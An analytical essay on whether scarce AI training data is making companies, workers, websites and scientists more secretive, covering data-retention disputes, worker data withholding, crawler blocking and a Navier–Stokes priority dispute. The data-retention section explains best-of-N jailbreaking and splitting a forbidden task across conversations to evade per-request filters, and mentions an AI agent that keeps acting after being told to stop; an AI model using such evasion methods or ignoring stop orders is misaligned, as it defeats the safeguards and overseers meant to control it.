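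For now, the uncertainty gives companies reason to be more careful. The law requires owners to take reasonable steps to protect their secrets, and James Pooley, another of the lawyers, expects courts to demand stronger protections as AI improves, as they did when hacking became more common. In January 2026, a California judge rejected a trade secrets claim against OpenAI, reasoning that the plaintiff had given up the secret by entering it into ChatGPT. Many companies have banned public chatbots and moved to private AI systems. A company that wants to keep its legal rights therefore has a reason to limit access to its secrets even if it isn't worried about a particular competitor.

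### What to expect for different kinds of knowledge

Companies will probably find it harder to keep secrets that customers can examine, such as the code in installed programs. Software patents have offered less protection since the *Alice* decision, so software companies have more reason to keep programs on their own servers and sell access over the internet. If they do, outsiders will have fewer finished programs to reverse-engineer.

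Drug companies will probably continue to patent new drugs. They patented more after trade secret law became stronger, and a patented molecule is easy to identify. If AI discovers more drugs, the public will probably learn about many of them from patent applications. The laboratory data used to train the AI could still be kept secret, because a company can patent a molecule without publishing all its experiments.

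Companies became less willing to patent processes when trade secrets gained stronger legal protection, and training recipes are processes. Developers will probably keep the most valuable recipes secret too, even if competitors rediscover them within months. As AI agents run more of the experiments, these secrets may not last as long. Hiding a recipe would then be less useful, but developers still might not publish it.

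Customer lists and other information that AI can assemble from public sources are likely to lose some of their legal protection, and their owners can't patent them instead. Some owners will stop trying to keep the information secret, while others may remove the public clues that make it easy to find. For example, a supplier might stop naming its customers on its website.

Private records such as an insurer's claims files are the most likely to stay secret. Competitors can't reconstruct them from a product or from public sources, and the owner can't patent them. If AI developers offer more for exclusive access, owners have a stronger reason to guard them, and small companies may rely on non-disclosure agreements as they did after the *Alice* decision. Most of these records were never public, so the greater loss would come if hospitals or laboratories that now publish data began to withhold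 it.

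## Are companies, workers and websites already holding back?

Companies, workers and websites all have human-made data that AI developers want, so new secrecy should show up among them first. This secrecy matters more to the public when it keeps data from everyone, not just from AI developers. If a programmer stops answering strangers' questions online, everyone loses answers they could have read, whereas a bank that refuses to give an AI developer its lending records takes nothing from the public, which never had them.

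### The dispute over stored conversations

Many businesses use AI under a contract term called zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began making an exception for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It stores every prompt and answer for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Nothing changed for the company's other models, or for people with ordinary subscriptions, whose conversations it already stored.

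Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. In "best-of-N jailbreaking," an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. If each version has a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 percent. A filter that examines each request separately can't detect that the same person sent all 500.

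Attackers can also split a task into parts that look harmless. An OpenAI executive gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A provider that deletes each conversation immediately can still refuse an obviously dangerous request, but it can't connect the two conversations or review them after an attack.

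Stored conversations also help a provider check the model's own behavior. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions an AI agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop, a problem that may become clear only over a long task.

Anthropic said none of its staff could read the stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers could read a conversation if, for example, an automated system flagged it, and a log they couldn't alter would record each access. Many customers still objected. A consultant quoted in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) said companies had an "almost allergic reaction." Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

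The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on questions it keeps private, also declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5, because Anthropic would have stored the questions as a safety measure. A test loses its value if a developer can train on the questions, so the foundation had a good reason for secrecy. But the public lost an independent measurement of a leading model, which is the clearest harm to outside oversight in the dispute.

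In August, Anthropic wrote in a risk report that the rule would probably be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. A week later, on 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. It also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which works as follows:

1. The customer's conversations stay on computers the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own computers, encrypted with keys that only the customer has.
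2. Automated software looks for suspicious patterns across related conversations.
3. If the software finds one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how serious it is, but its staff don't see the conversations.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act. The customer gets a fuller alert and can choose to share the conversations, for instance to appeal.

A day later, an Anthropic employee, Sholto Douglas, confirmed that the company was working on something similar with more than 100 customers, The Stack reported. Anthropic announced the system at the start of September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says customers can keep the stored conversations in their own cloud accounts and receive warnings directly, without Anthropic staff needing to review anything. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor with zero data retention.

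OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post from the AI consultancy Convective. In November, Anthropic still defaulted to 30 days of storage for its newest public model, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Covered Models* described zero retention for eligible businesses as a temporary arrangement that the company could withdraw. The June rule continued to apply to subscribers who weren't enterprise customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. OpenAI also reserves the right in its developer documentation to make particular models ineligible for zero retention.

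Large customers therefore won back most of what they had lost within three months, and both companies say they can still detect attacks that unfold over many conversations. But who holds the evidence has changed. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), explains that Anthropic wanted enough material to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI prefers to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer. Gogia considers the design feasible but hard to verify, and says that moving investigations to the customer doesn't eliminate the work.

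That arrangement should work well when a criminal has stolen a bank's password, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It works less well when one of the bank's own employees has misused the model, because the bank may prefer to keep that secret. An AI company that sees only a label can block the account, but it may never learn how the person got past its safeguards.

Courts could also lose evidence. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs for a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times*, and OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention because it had never stored their data. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, neither company has said whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's own servers in a case against the AI company. Neither had published an independent audit of its new system. The software has to read the conversations to scan them, so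 customers have to trust that it reports only what the companies say it does.

### Why companies don't trust AI developers with their data

OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts already bar them by default from training on business customers' data. Anthropic says it has never trained on that data without explicit permission and never will.

Despite these assurances, Forlini reports that some executives expect their company's "secret sauce" to reach competitors through AI models, or expect the AI developers to become competitors themselves, as Nadella warned in July. Data security experts told Forlini that a developer could learn how its customers operate without training directly on their data. OpenAI and Anthropic both collect metadata, which is information about how customers use a service. OpenAI says it uses this to understand how people use its products, and Anthropic says it combines and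 anonymises its data and doesn't train on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Outsiders know little about what the metadata contains.

The same article, which summarises reporting by The Information, names Nvidia and Palantir among the companies that have restricted their use of advanced models. Palantir sells an alternative, so it isn't a typical customer. Some companies limit which models employees may use and for which tasks, and others demand assurances about how the developer will handle their data. Forlini describes a wider interest in open models, which a company can download and run on its own equipment. This keeps the data away from the developer, but takes more technical skill and may mean using a less capable model.

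Many of the objections to data retention have little to do with the data's value for training. A company that lets a new supplier store its data may have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. Rules also limit who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. A hospital or law firm would have these obligations even if AI developers had unlimited text, so the dispute is weak evidence that scarcity is making companies more secretive.

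Refusals to provide training data are closer to the prediction. A large American financial services firm, a large utility and an enterprise software company have each turned down such requests, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026), which also draws on The Information. Banks have years of records on lending and fraud that would help a developer build AI for finance. Companies that hold such knowledge worry that sharing it would help a future competitor. Jones and Tonetti's model of data sharing predicts this kind of hoarding.

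Biotech companies have reason for the same worry, since any unpublished experiments they give Anthropic could be going to a rival drug developer. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun its own drug discovery, including work on rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* says that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from finance, biotech and energy to develop superhuman AI in those fields, and that many companies don't trust them with it.

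Yet the same October announcement lists six organisations that work closely with Anthropic on new medicines, including the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. Jensen (2026) reports in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* that the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk will use Anthropic's Claude Science. Drug companies are clearly not avoiding AI developers altogether, although a company can use a model while refusing to provide training data.

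Three refusals by unnamed companies don't show how common refusal is, because nobody has published the number of requests or the prices offered. But all three companies were presumably still in business, unlike Spirit Airlines and many of the start-ups that have sold their records. This fits the idea that companies sell most readily when they no longer have to compete.

PYMNTS reports that AI developers are looking for ways around companies' refusals that don't require the companies to share data directly. One way is to hire a bank's former employees, as Mercor already does. So even if a company refuses to sell its records, keeping its knowledge private still depends on what its workers are willing to share.

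### What workers do when they learn about AI training

Much of a company's know-how exists only in its employees' heads. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) studies what happens when workers realise that records of their work can train an AI system to do their job.

*The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes the experiment in the March 2026 version of the paper. The 971 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A random half watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of what workers do, including the participants' own survey answers. The others watched a similar video that didn't mention this. The researchers then offered everyone $10 to use their past survey data. Of those who had learned about AI training, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others.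 Those who had learned about AI training were also less willing to take part in future surveys at their usual rate of pay.

With about 485 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is roughly 10 to 22 percentage points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Even so, 59 percent of the informed group took the money.

The September 2025 draft of the paper uses a slightly different sample of 1,039 employed Americans and gives more detail about their jobs. More than 80 percent said they knew things about dealing with clients or managing projects that their employer had never written down. Those who learned about AI training said they would be more likely to refuse extra monitoring and to withhold documentation of their work. Some participants had useful work information in personal emails, private chats or their own AI prompts. In this group,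 learning about AI training made people about 6 percent less willing to share any of it with their employer.

Workers can't hold back everything. Cullen and colleagues cite a 2024 OECD survey in which about 90 percent of American firms said they monitored their workers in some way. Three-quarters collected data this way, and nine in ten of those gave workers no way to opt out. An adjuster whose employer records every call can't hide what happens on the calls, but can stop explaining decisions.

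### Why withholding can hurt workers and employers

Cullen and colleagues use a bargaining model to explain why workers would withhold knowledge. A firm employs workers for two periods. In each period the two sides agree on a wage, and then the worker decides how much knowledge to use on the job. The contract can't demand a particular amount, because the firm doesn't know what the worker knows. The firm can use whatever the worker reveals in the first period to train an AI system, which will produce some output in the second period even if the worker leaves. This weakens the worker's position in the second wage negotiation.

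In a simplified example, one worker can produce 10 a year and splits each year's gain from the job equally with the firm. Without AI, each earns 5 a year for two years. Now suppose the firm can train an AI system to reproduce 60 percent of whatever the worker reveals in the first year.

| | Worker's pay, year 1 | Worker's pay, year 2 | Worker's total | Firm's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
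| AI, and the worker doesn't know | 5 | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| AI, and the worker hides half | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 9 |

In the second row, the worker reveals everything and the AI system can produce 6 alone. Hiring the worker again adds 4, and the worker gets half of that, or 2. In the third row, the worker hides half of what they know, so the AI system can produce only 3 alone and the worker earns 3.5 in the second year. But the firm expects this and pays less in the first year, because it gets only half the output.

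The worker would have done better to share everything, for a total of 7. But a promise to share isn't credible. Once the first year's wage is fixed, hiding knowledge raises the second year's pay from 2 to 3.5, so the worker will hide it. The firm also ends up with less than it had without AI. Cullen and colleagues show that this can happen in their full model too, and that a firm may therefore gain by committing not to train AI on its workers' data.

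### Who should own the records

In the 2025 draft, 70 percent of the informed participants wanted the right to negotiate over their own work data and sell it, making this the most popular of three proposed policies. In the model, individual ownership stops people from withholding data, because they can charge for what they reveal. But it can leave them worse off than if AI didn't exist.

Suppose two adjusters have the same know-how, and an AI system trained on either one's records would add 6 to the firm's output. If either adjuster refuses to sell, the firm loses nothing, because it can buy from the other. Neither has anything to bargain with, so the firm pays nothing for the data and keeps the whole 6. The AI system then also weakens both adjusters' position when they negotiate their wages.

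When the adjusters own the data and negotiate as a group, the firm has no data if talks break down. The adjusters can therefore demand a share of the full 6, or 3 if the two sides split it equally. Cullen and colleagues find that under collective ownership workers share everything they know, and both the workers and the firm do better than they would without AI.

This seems to conflict with Jones and Tonetti's finding that individual ownership usually comes close to the best outcome. The two cases differ because an adjuster competes with the software that learns from their work, while a patient who sells a medical image does not. Dai and colleagues also recommend that people who produce data bargain through a single body, for much the same reason.

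Collective ownership would be harder to run than the model suggests because, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge, the model leaves out conflicts within a union. An adjuster about to retire would gain from a quick sale at the expense of younger colleagues. One with unusual expertise might get a better price by selling alone.

The experiment's biggest limitation is its sample. Many people on Prolific earn extra money by answering surveys, and the researchers offered to buy answers that could train an AI system to replace them, an unusually direct threat. Participants who refused to sell their survey data gave up only $10, while an employee who refuses to document a process might lose a promotion. Participants had also just watched a video about AI training, and its effect may fade. For documentation and monitoring, the experiment recorded only what people said they would do. It therefore shows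 that knowing about AI training can change behaviour, but not how much workers are withholding from their employers.

Outsiders would lose little of this knowledge unless workers also shared less of it publicly, for instance by giving fewer talks or posting less advice online.

### Websites that turn AI crawlers away

Website owners can ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically, to stay out by listing them in a file called robots.txt. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) of the Data Provenance Initiative, which studies where AI training data comes from, examined 14,000 web domains used in training datasets. One of these datasets is C4, a cleaned-up selection of pages from Common Crawl. In one year, from 2023 to 2024, owners put about 5 percent of the text in C4 completely off limits. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the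 figure was at least 28 percent. Websites' terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of the text.

Blocking has also become easier. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, has blocked AI crawlers on sites new to its service unless the owner allows them.

The timing of the increase in blocking and its concentration among the most valuable sites both fit the prediction that owners withdraw material once AI developers want it. But OpenAI explained how to block its training crawler only in August 2023, so part of the increase reflects a new option. Some owners object to AI companies using their work without payment, and others to the cost of serving so many automated visits. Several large publishers have sold licences to the same companies whose crawlers they restrict, which makes blocking look more like a way to get paid than an attempt at secrecy.

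A blocked page usually remains open to human readers, so a journalist can still read an article that OpenAI's crawler is not allowed to copy. Researchers who need millions of pages are worse off, because if a site's owner also blocks Common Crawl's crawler, new pages from that site no longer enter the free archive that academics use. Longpre and colleagues warn that the restrictions affect non-commercial and academic work as well as commercial AI. Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and a careful university team will obey a request that a less scrupulous developer ignores, so the blocks may keep out researchers more effectively than the companies they target.

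Blocking AI crawlers can also reduce a publisher's own traffic. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, compared news publishers that blocked the crawlers with publishers that didn't. They estimated that blocking reduced large publishers' total traffic by 23 percent and visits from real people by 14 percent. This may be because chatbots send fewer readers to sites they can't use. Publishers that block may differ from the others in ways the comparison doesn't account for, but if the estimate is roughly right, a publisher needs a good licence fee to make blocking worthwhile.

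### Why people answer fewer questions in public

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, and AI developers have used its archive to train their models. Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, cites an estimate by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that ChatGPT's launch reduced the number of questions posted there by 16 percent. The later published version of their research found that activity fell by about 25 percent within six months, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time.

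Gans argues that contributions are nevertheless unlikely to dry up. In the model, someone posts a question, and one possible contributor after another sees it until somebody answers. An answer is worth αV to every contributor, whoever gives it, because they all like the site to be useful. The person who answers also gets u, which stands for enjoyment or reputation, and bears a cost of C + c. C is the general difficulty of the question, and c varies between people. Since others may answer instead, each contributor is tempted to wait. People answer only if their own c is below a threshold ĉ, given by

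αV + u − (C + ĉ) = αV · δF/(1 − (1 − F)δ).

Here F is the chance that the next contributor's cost is below the threshold, and δ, which is less than 1, measures how patient people are. The left side is the gain from answering, and the right side is the gain from waiting for someone else.

Now an AI system answers the easy questions, those that would have taken contributors less effort than some level c₀. The questions remaining on the site are harder, so a contributor has less reason to expect that someone else will answer. Waiting becomes less attractive, and people become willing to answer harder questions than before.

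For example, let αV be 10, u be 2, C be 4 and δ be 0.9, with c spread evenly between 0 and 10. Without AI, the threshold is about 1.8. If AI handles everything below 1, the threshold rises to about 2.4. People and AI together then cover a wider range of questions, which is the basis for Gans's optimism.

But in this example, the chance that the next person to see a remaining question will answer it falls from about 18 percent to 14 percent. In Gans's equation, a higher threshold always goes with a lower chance that any one contributor will answer. People write harder answers, but more slowly, and they stop writing easy ones.

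Contributions stop completely if the AI system gets good enough. In the example, this happens once it can handle any question with a c of up to 8, because no remaining question is worth a person's time. Gans doesn't see this as a loss, since the AI system can then answer every question that people would have answered. That is reasonable for a stable programming language, but when a new language or a new kind of fault appears, nobody may be left in the habit of explaining it in public.

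Gans names several other ways in which the supply could fail:

- *Money.* A site that depends on advertising may lose so many visitors that it has to close.
- *Reputation.* If fewer users are around to reward good answers, u falls.
- *Resentment.* Contributors may dislike giving free training data to commercial AI companies, which also lowers u. If u drops to zero in the example, the chance of an answer falls from 14 percent to 8 percent.
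- *Concentration.* AI may improve fastest for popular programming languages and draw still more people to them, while less popular ones decline.

AI companies could pay for answers instead. Gans finds that they would pay for too few, partly because contributors have more reason to wait if they expect others to be paid.

Early evidence on who stopped contributing to Stack Overflow is mixed. Gans cites a study by Gallea which found that the remaining questions were more complex on average and the answers possibly better, as Gans's model predicts. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the quality of posts, and posting fell similarly among experienced and inexperienced users, which suggests that the site was losing more than easy questions. Both studies cover the first months after ChatGPT appeared, and AI models have become far better at programming since then.

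Most of the programmers who left Stack Overflow probably did so because asking a chatbot was quicker, not because they wanted to keep anything secret. Exchanges that anyone could once have read are now private, and the AI company may be the only outsider with a record of them. If the programmer has an ordinary ChatGPT account and hasn't opted out, OpenAI can also train on them. The AI company then gains knowledge that the public loses, whereas a bank that refuses to sell its files keeps them from AI companies. Scarce data is a result of this shift rather than its cause, because people who use AI post less new text on the public web.

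## Are scientists and AI companies publishing less?

Secrecy caused by scarce data can deprive the public only of what people would otherwise have shared, and scientists share more than almost anyone. If they held back, the public would lose results and ideas it now gets for free. AI companies also employ many scientists, and much of what the public knows about how language models work comes from those scientists' papers.

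### Why scientists publish

The first scientist to publish a discovery gets credit for it, which leads to jobs, grants and the respect of colleagues. The scientist keeps only that credit, since anyone may then build on the discovery. People without that incentive to publish have often kept valuable knowledge to themselves. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) gives the example of the Chamberlens, a family of midwives in 17th-century England who hid the design of their forceps for three generations.

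Scientists have good reason to publish finished results quickly, because whoever publishes second gets little credit, but they have much less reason to talk about unfinished results.

Scientists who work for companies usually want to publish too, but their papers may help competitors. In a model by Gans and colleagues, the company and the scientist negotiate the scientist's wage together with whether to keep the research secret, publish it, patent it, or both publish and patent it.

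The scientist gets w + bd, where w is the wage, d is how much the paper discloses and b is how much the scientist values disclosure. The company gets

Π − k − w − F(Π − π),

where Π is its profit if nobody imitates the product, π is its profit if somebody does, F is the chance of imitation and k is the cost of the research. Adding the two payoffs gives

bd + Π − k − F(Π − π).

The wage doesn't affect the total because it only moves money from one side to the other. Both sides therefore prefer the option with the largest total and use the wage to divide it.

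Suppose the product earns 100 without an imitator and 40 with one, and the research costs 20. A full paper is worth 10 to the scientist but raises the chance of imitation from 20 to 50 percent. A patent blocks half of all imitators. The patent document also reveals some information, which would make the chance of imitation 30 percent if the patent blocked no one.

| Choice | Chance of imitation | Profit before the wage | Value of the paper to the scientist | Total |
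|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 20% | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| Paper only | 50% | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Patent only | 15% | 71 | 0 | 71 |
| Patent and paper | 25% | 65 | 10 | 75 |

The best choice is to both patent the research and publish it. Once the company has a patent, the paper adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of imitation, because the patent stops some imitators and already discloses part of what the paper contains. The paper costs the company 6 and is worth 10 to the scientist. If the scientist could earn 20 elsewhere and the two sides split the gains equally, the wage is 37.5 with the paper and 45.5 without it, so the scientist gives up 8 in wages to publish. Earlier research by Stern also found that scientists at real companies earned less if they could publish.

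Strong patents can make companies more open. Between 1985 and 1997, scientists at the drug company Merck published more than 10,000 papers, while those at the chip maker Intel published 665. Patents may explain part of the gap, since the Yale survey found that they work unusually well for drugs, but Merck and Intel also did very different kinds of research.

AI developers mostly lack this protection, because nobody can patent raw data and a patent on a training method is hard to enforce. Without a patent, publishing the paper in the example costs the company 18, so it chooses secrecy. Scarce data could discourage publication even where patents work. If exclusive data raised the company's profit when it has no imitator from 100 to 160, publishing would cost it 12 even with a patent, so it would patent its research but not publish a paper.

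### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A dispute in September 2026 showed how quickly an AI company can now catch up with scientists who haven't published. The dispute was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts smooth could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blow-up. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for an answer.

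Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem for about a year as a private project. They followed a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Spain, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 15 August they found a blow-up in the Euler equations, a simpler version that leaves out viscosity. Within a week they had checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. They used several AI models, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

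OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. It had just begun training a much stronger internal model, so it set the model to work on all the open prize problems. Nearly 100 AI agents found a blow-up in the Euler equations, without any outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups. On 5 September, 88 hours after the effort began, a group of about 10,000 agents found a blow-up with a smooth outside force. OpenAI told reporters that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

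OpenAI says it realised only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says it contacted them on 6 September, after finishing, to offer a joint announcement. Buckmaster reports emailing a mathematician at OpenAI earlier, on 3 September, out of worry about the rumours, and getting a reply the same day that asked for details so that the two sides could avoid competing.

Buckmaster says that on calls on 6 September, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked for a rival. When Buckmaster threatened to go public, Bubeck allegedly asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory." No independent process has tested the two accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

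Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI's model had learned from the drafts in Codex. OpenAI staff replied that the model didn't look up user data, but Buckmaster says they didn't answer a second question about training. On 8 September, OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It added that "de-identified data derived from their usage" was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it couldn't rule this out.

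A day later OpenAI went further, telling *The New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Those two months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the project. Buckmaster has never claimed to know that OpenAI used the drafts, and has asked for an independent investigation.

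The proofs don't settle the matter. According to Scientific American, Bubeck said OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem in a totally different way, but its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. Buckmaster found the similarity suspicious because almost nobody else was using that approach. But both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, according to Quanta Magazine, and OpenAI's agents could search a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI had also given separate groups of agents the forced and unforced versions of the problem, both of which appear in the official prize description. So the agents could have found the method without seeing anyone's drafts.

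Both sides agree that OpenAI began its work after hearing a rumour. Even a rumour with no mathematics in it can help a competitor if it suggests that a problem is within reach, and so worth spending millions of dollars on computing.

The dispute also led Buckmaster and Alpöge to publish sooner. They had wanted to spend weeks turning proofs written largely by AI into something people could read. Instead they released them in rough form on 7 September, and Buckmaster apologised for the quality.

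### Why Terence Tao fears more secrecy

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, responded to the dispute with a warning about mathematics as a whole. AI tools have made many problems that once differed widely in difficulty easy to solve, so mathematicians can no longer use difficulty to find promising new ones. Tao thinks promising problems have therefore become the scarce resource. If even a rumour that someone is working on one can set off a huge AI effort, researchers have a reason to stop sharing "any promising research directions with the broader community," as Live Science quotes him.

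The danger Tao describes is separate from a shortage of training data. A developer short of data wants people's solutions to train on, but in his account a developer needs only the question, because its AI can find the solution. Unlimited training data wouldn't remove this danger and might increase it by making models better at mathematics. If OpenAI had trained on Buckmaster's drafts, the dispute would also be about unique data, but nobody has shown that it did.

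Researchers who fear that a rival will finish first might respond by keeping their work secret or publishing sooner. Suppose a project takes a year, and the rate at which someone else would finish first is 0.1 a year. The researcher's chance of being first is e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent. If word gets out and the rate rises to 2 a year, so that a rival would need six months on average, the chance falls to e^(−2), or about 14 percent. Telling nobody would keep the chance at about 90 percent, and publishing after one month would make it about 85 percent even if word got out.

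The public waits a year for an idea if the researcher keeps quiet, but gets it early and unfinished if the researcher rushes to publish. Buckmaster and Alpöge tried to keep quiet and then had to rush. Tao's warning is therefore more convincing about research directions than about finished results, which people may publish faster than before.

Tao also criticised AI companies for not disclosing which problems their systems fail to solve or how the systems reach their solutions. If mathematicians knew where AI fails, they could choose problems that a company was less likely to solve first, and might feel safer discussing them.

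### How other researchers have reacted

Some researchers want AI companies to be more open about how they get their results. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) argues that anyone who uses AI agents to prove something should explain in detail what they did, as experimental scientists do. This would let others learn the methods and make it easier to settle who was first. A group of mathematicians formed to advise OpenAI on releasing such results also asked for these details. The group wanted AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use.

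OpenAI did publish an outline of its effort, including how many agents it used and how it divided up the problem. It also says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. One reader of Woit's blog thought asking for more was unfair, since nobody expects human mathematicians to explain where their ideas came from if the proof is correct.

Another reader, Peter Shor, a computer scientist known for work on quantum computing, pointed out that these disputes are older than AI. Shor knew of someone who mentioned a problem and a general approach to a researcher at another university, and the researcher soon posted a similar result. Shor expects AI companies to make such disputes worse because they have more at stake. A third reader predicted that mathematicians would become as secretive as Andrew Wiles, who worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for years without telling most colleagues.

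Mathematicians also publish lists of unsolved problems, partly to give students and young researchers something to work on. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026), a mathematician at Ohio State University, calls such a list "a bullseye painted on your field." Anderson gave AI models three problems from a public list in algebraic combinatorics. The models struggled with one but produced solutions to the other two in a couple of hours, though Anderson hadn't checked the solutions. Anderson contributed no mathematics and mostly told the models to keep going.

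Students would lose a common way into research if the people who keep these lists took them down. Anderson, however, put the prompts and the resulting papers online.

Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised OpenAI for releasing AI-written proofs in bulk, according to International Business Times UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026). He warned that this could disrupt research and discourage young scholars. Counting papers would therefore be a poor test of Tao's warning, because the number could rise even while mathematicians told each other less about what they planned to do next.

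Biologists have similar worries. *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), Research POP's summary of an article in *Science*, describes one case. After Anthropic announced a newly identified enzyme system, the computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said that members of their own group, who had spent years on enzymes of this kind, had given Claude drafts of unpublished papers. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts. Like Buckmaster, Mestre didn't claim to have proof that the company had used the work.

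An AI company might learn what researchers are working on from their chatbot questions, even if it never trained on their drafts. If only ten people in the world studied a certain enzyme and all of them started asking a chatbot about the same experiment, someone could tell from anonymous totals alone that the field was close to a result. The article in *Science* raises this as a possibility but gives no evidence that it happened in either case. The researchers it describes still use AI but want to know more about where their data goes. They are becoming more careful with AI companies, but aren't necessarily sharing less with other scientists.

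Nobody appears to have measured whether scientists are sharing less. The evidence so far is warnings and a few disputes, and three months after the Navier–Stokes announcement would be early to see a change. A better test would compare the number of talks on unfinished work and additions to lists of open problems before and after September 2026. If Tao is right, both should fall most in fields where AI is strongest.

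### What AI companies publish

For about a decade, big technology companies recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. After ChatGPT's release, leading companies began asking employees to keep their advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing, as Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported in early 2024.

To find out whether AI companies are publishing less, researchers would have to count the same companies' papers year by year and allow for changes in how much research each one does. Counting how many companies publish today wouldn't show a decline, because a company founded in 2024 that has no papers hasn't stopped publishing. Comparing all start-ups in 2020 with all start-ups in 2026 could also mislead. If hundreds of new companies that sell products built on other developers' models joined the group, the share that publishes would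 fall even if every older company published as much as before. Counting only papers that a company led also leaves out its contributions to papers led by universities.

The AI laboratory Google DeepMind offers better evidence of a change because its publication rules became stricter. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month delay for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). To keep competitors from benefiting from its research, DeepMind made it harder to publish commercially valuable techniques. The new rules also made it harder to publish work that could reveal weaknesses in its products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

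The public still learns about a technique after a six-month delay, although the information may be out of date. The obstacles to publishing work on product weaknesses matter more for outside oversight, because regulators and independent researchers need that information while people are using the product. The reported motive was competition, so DeepMind might have made the same decision even with unlimited training data.

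Secrecy may also have made it harder for DeepMind to hire and keep staff. In Gans and colleagues' model, a company that forbids publication has to pay scientists more or lose them to employers that offer a better mix of money and freedom. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks the movement of technical staff, found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. DeepMind's share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26.

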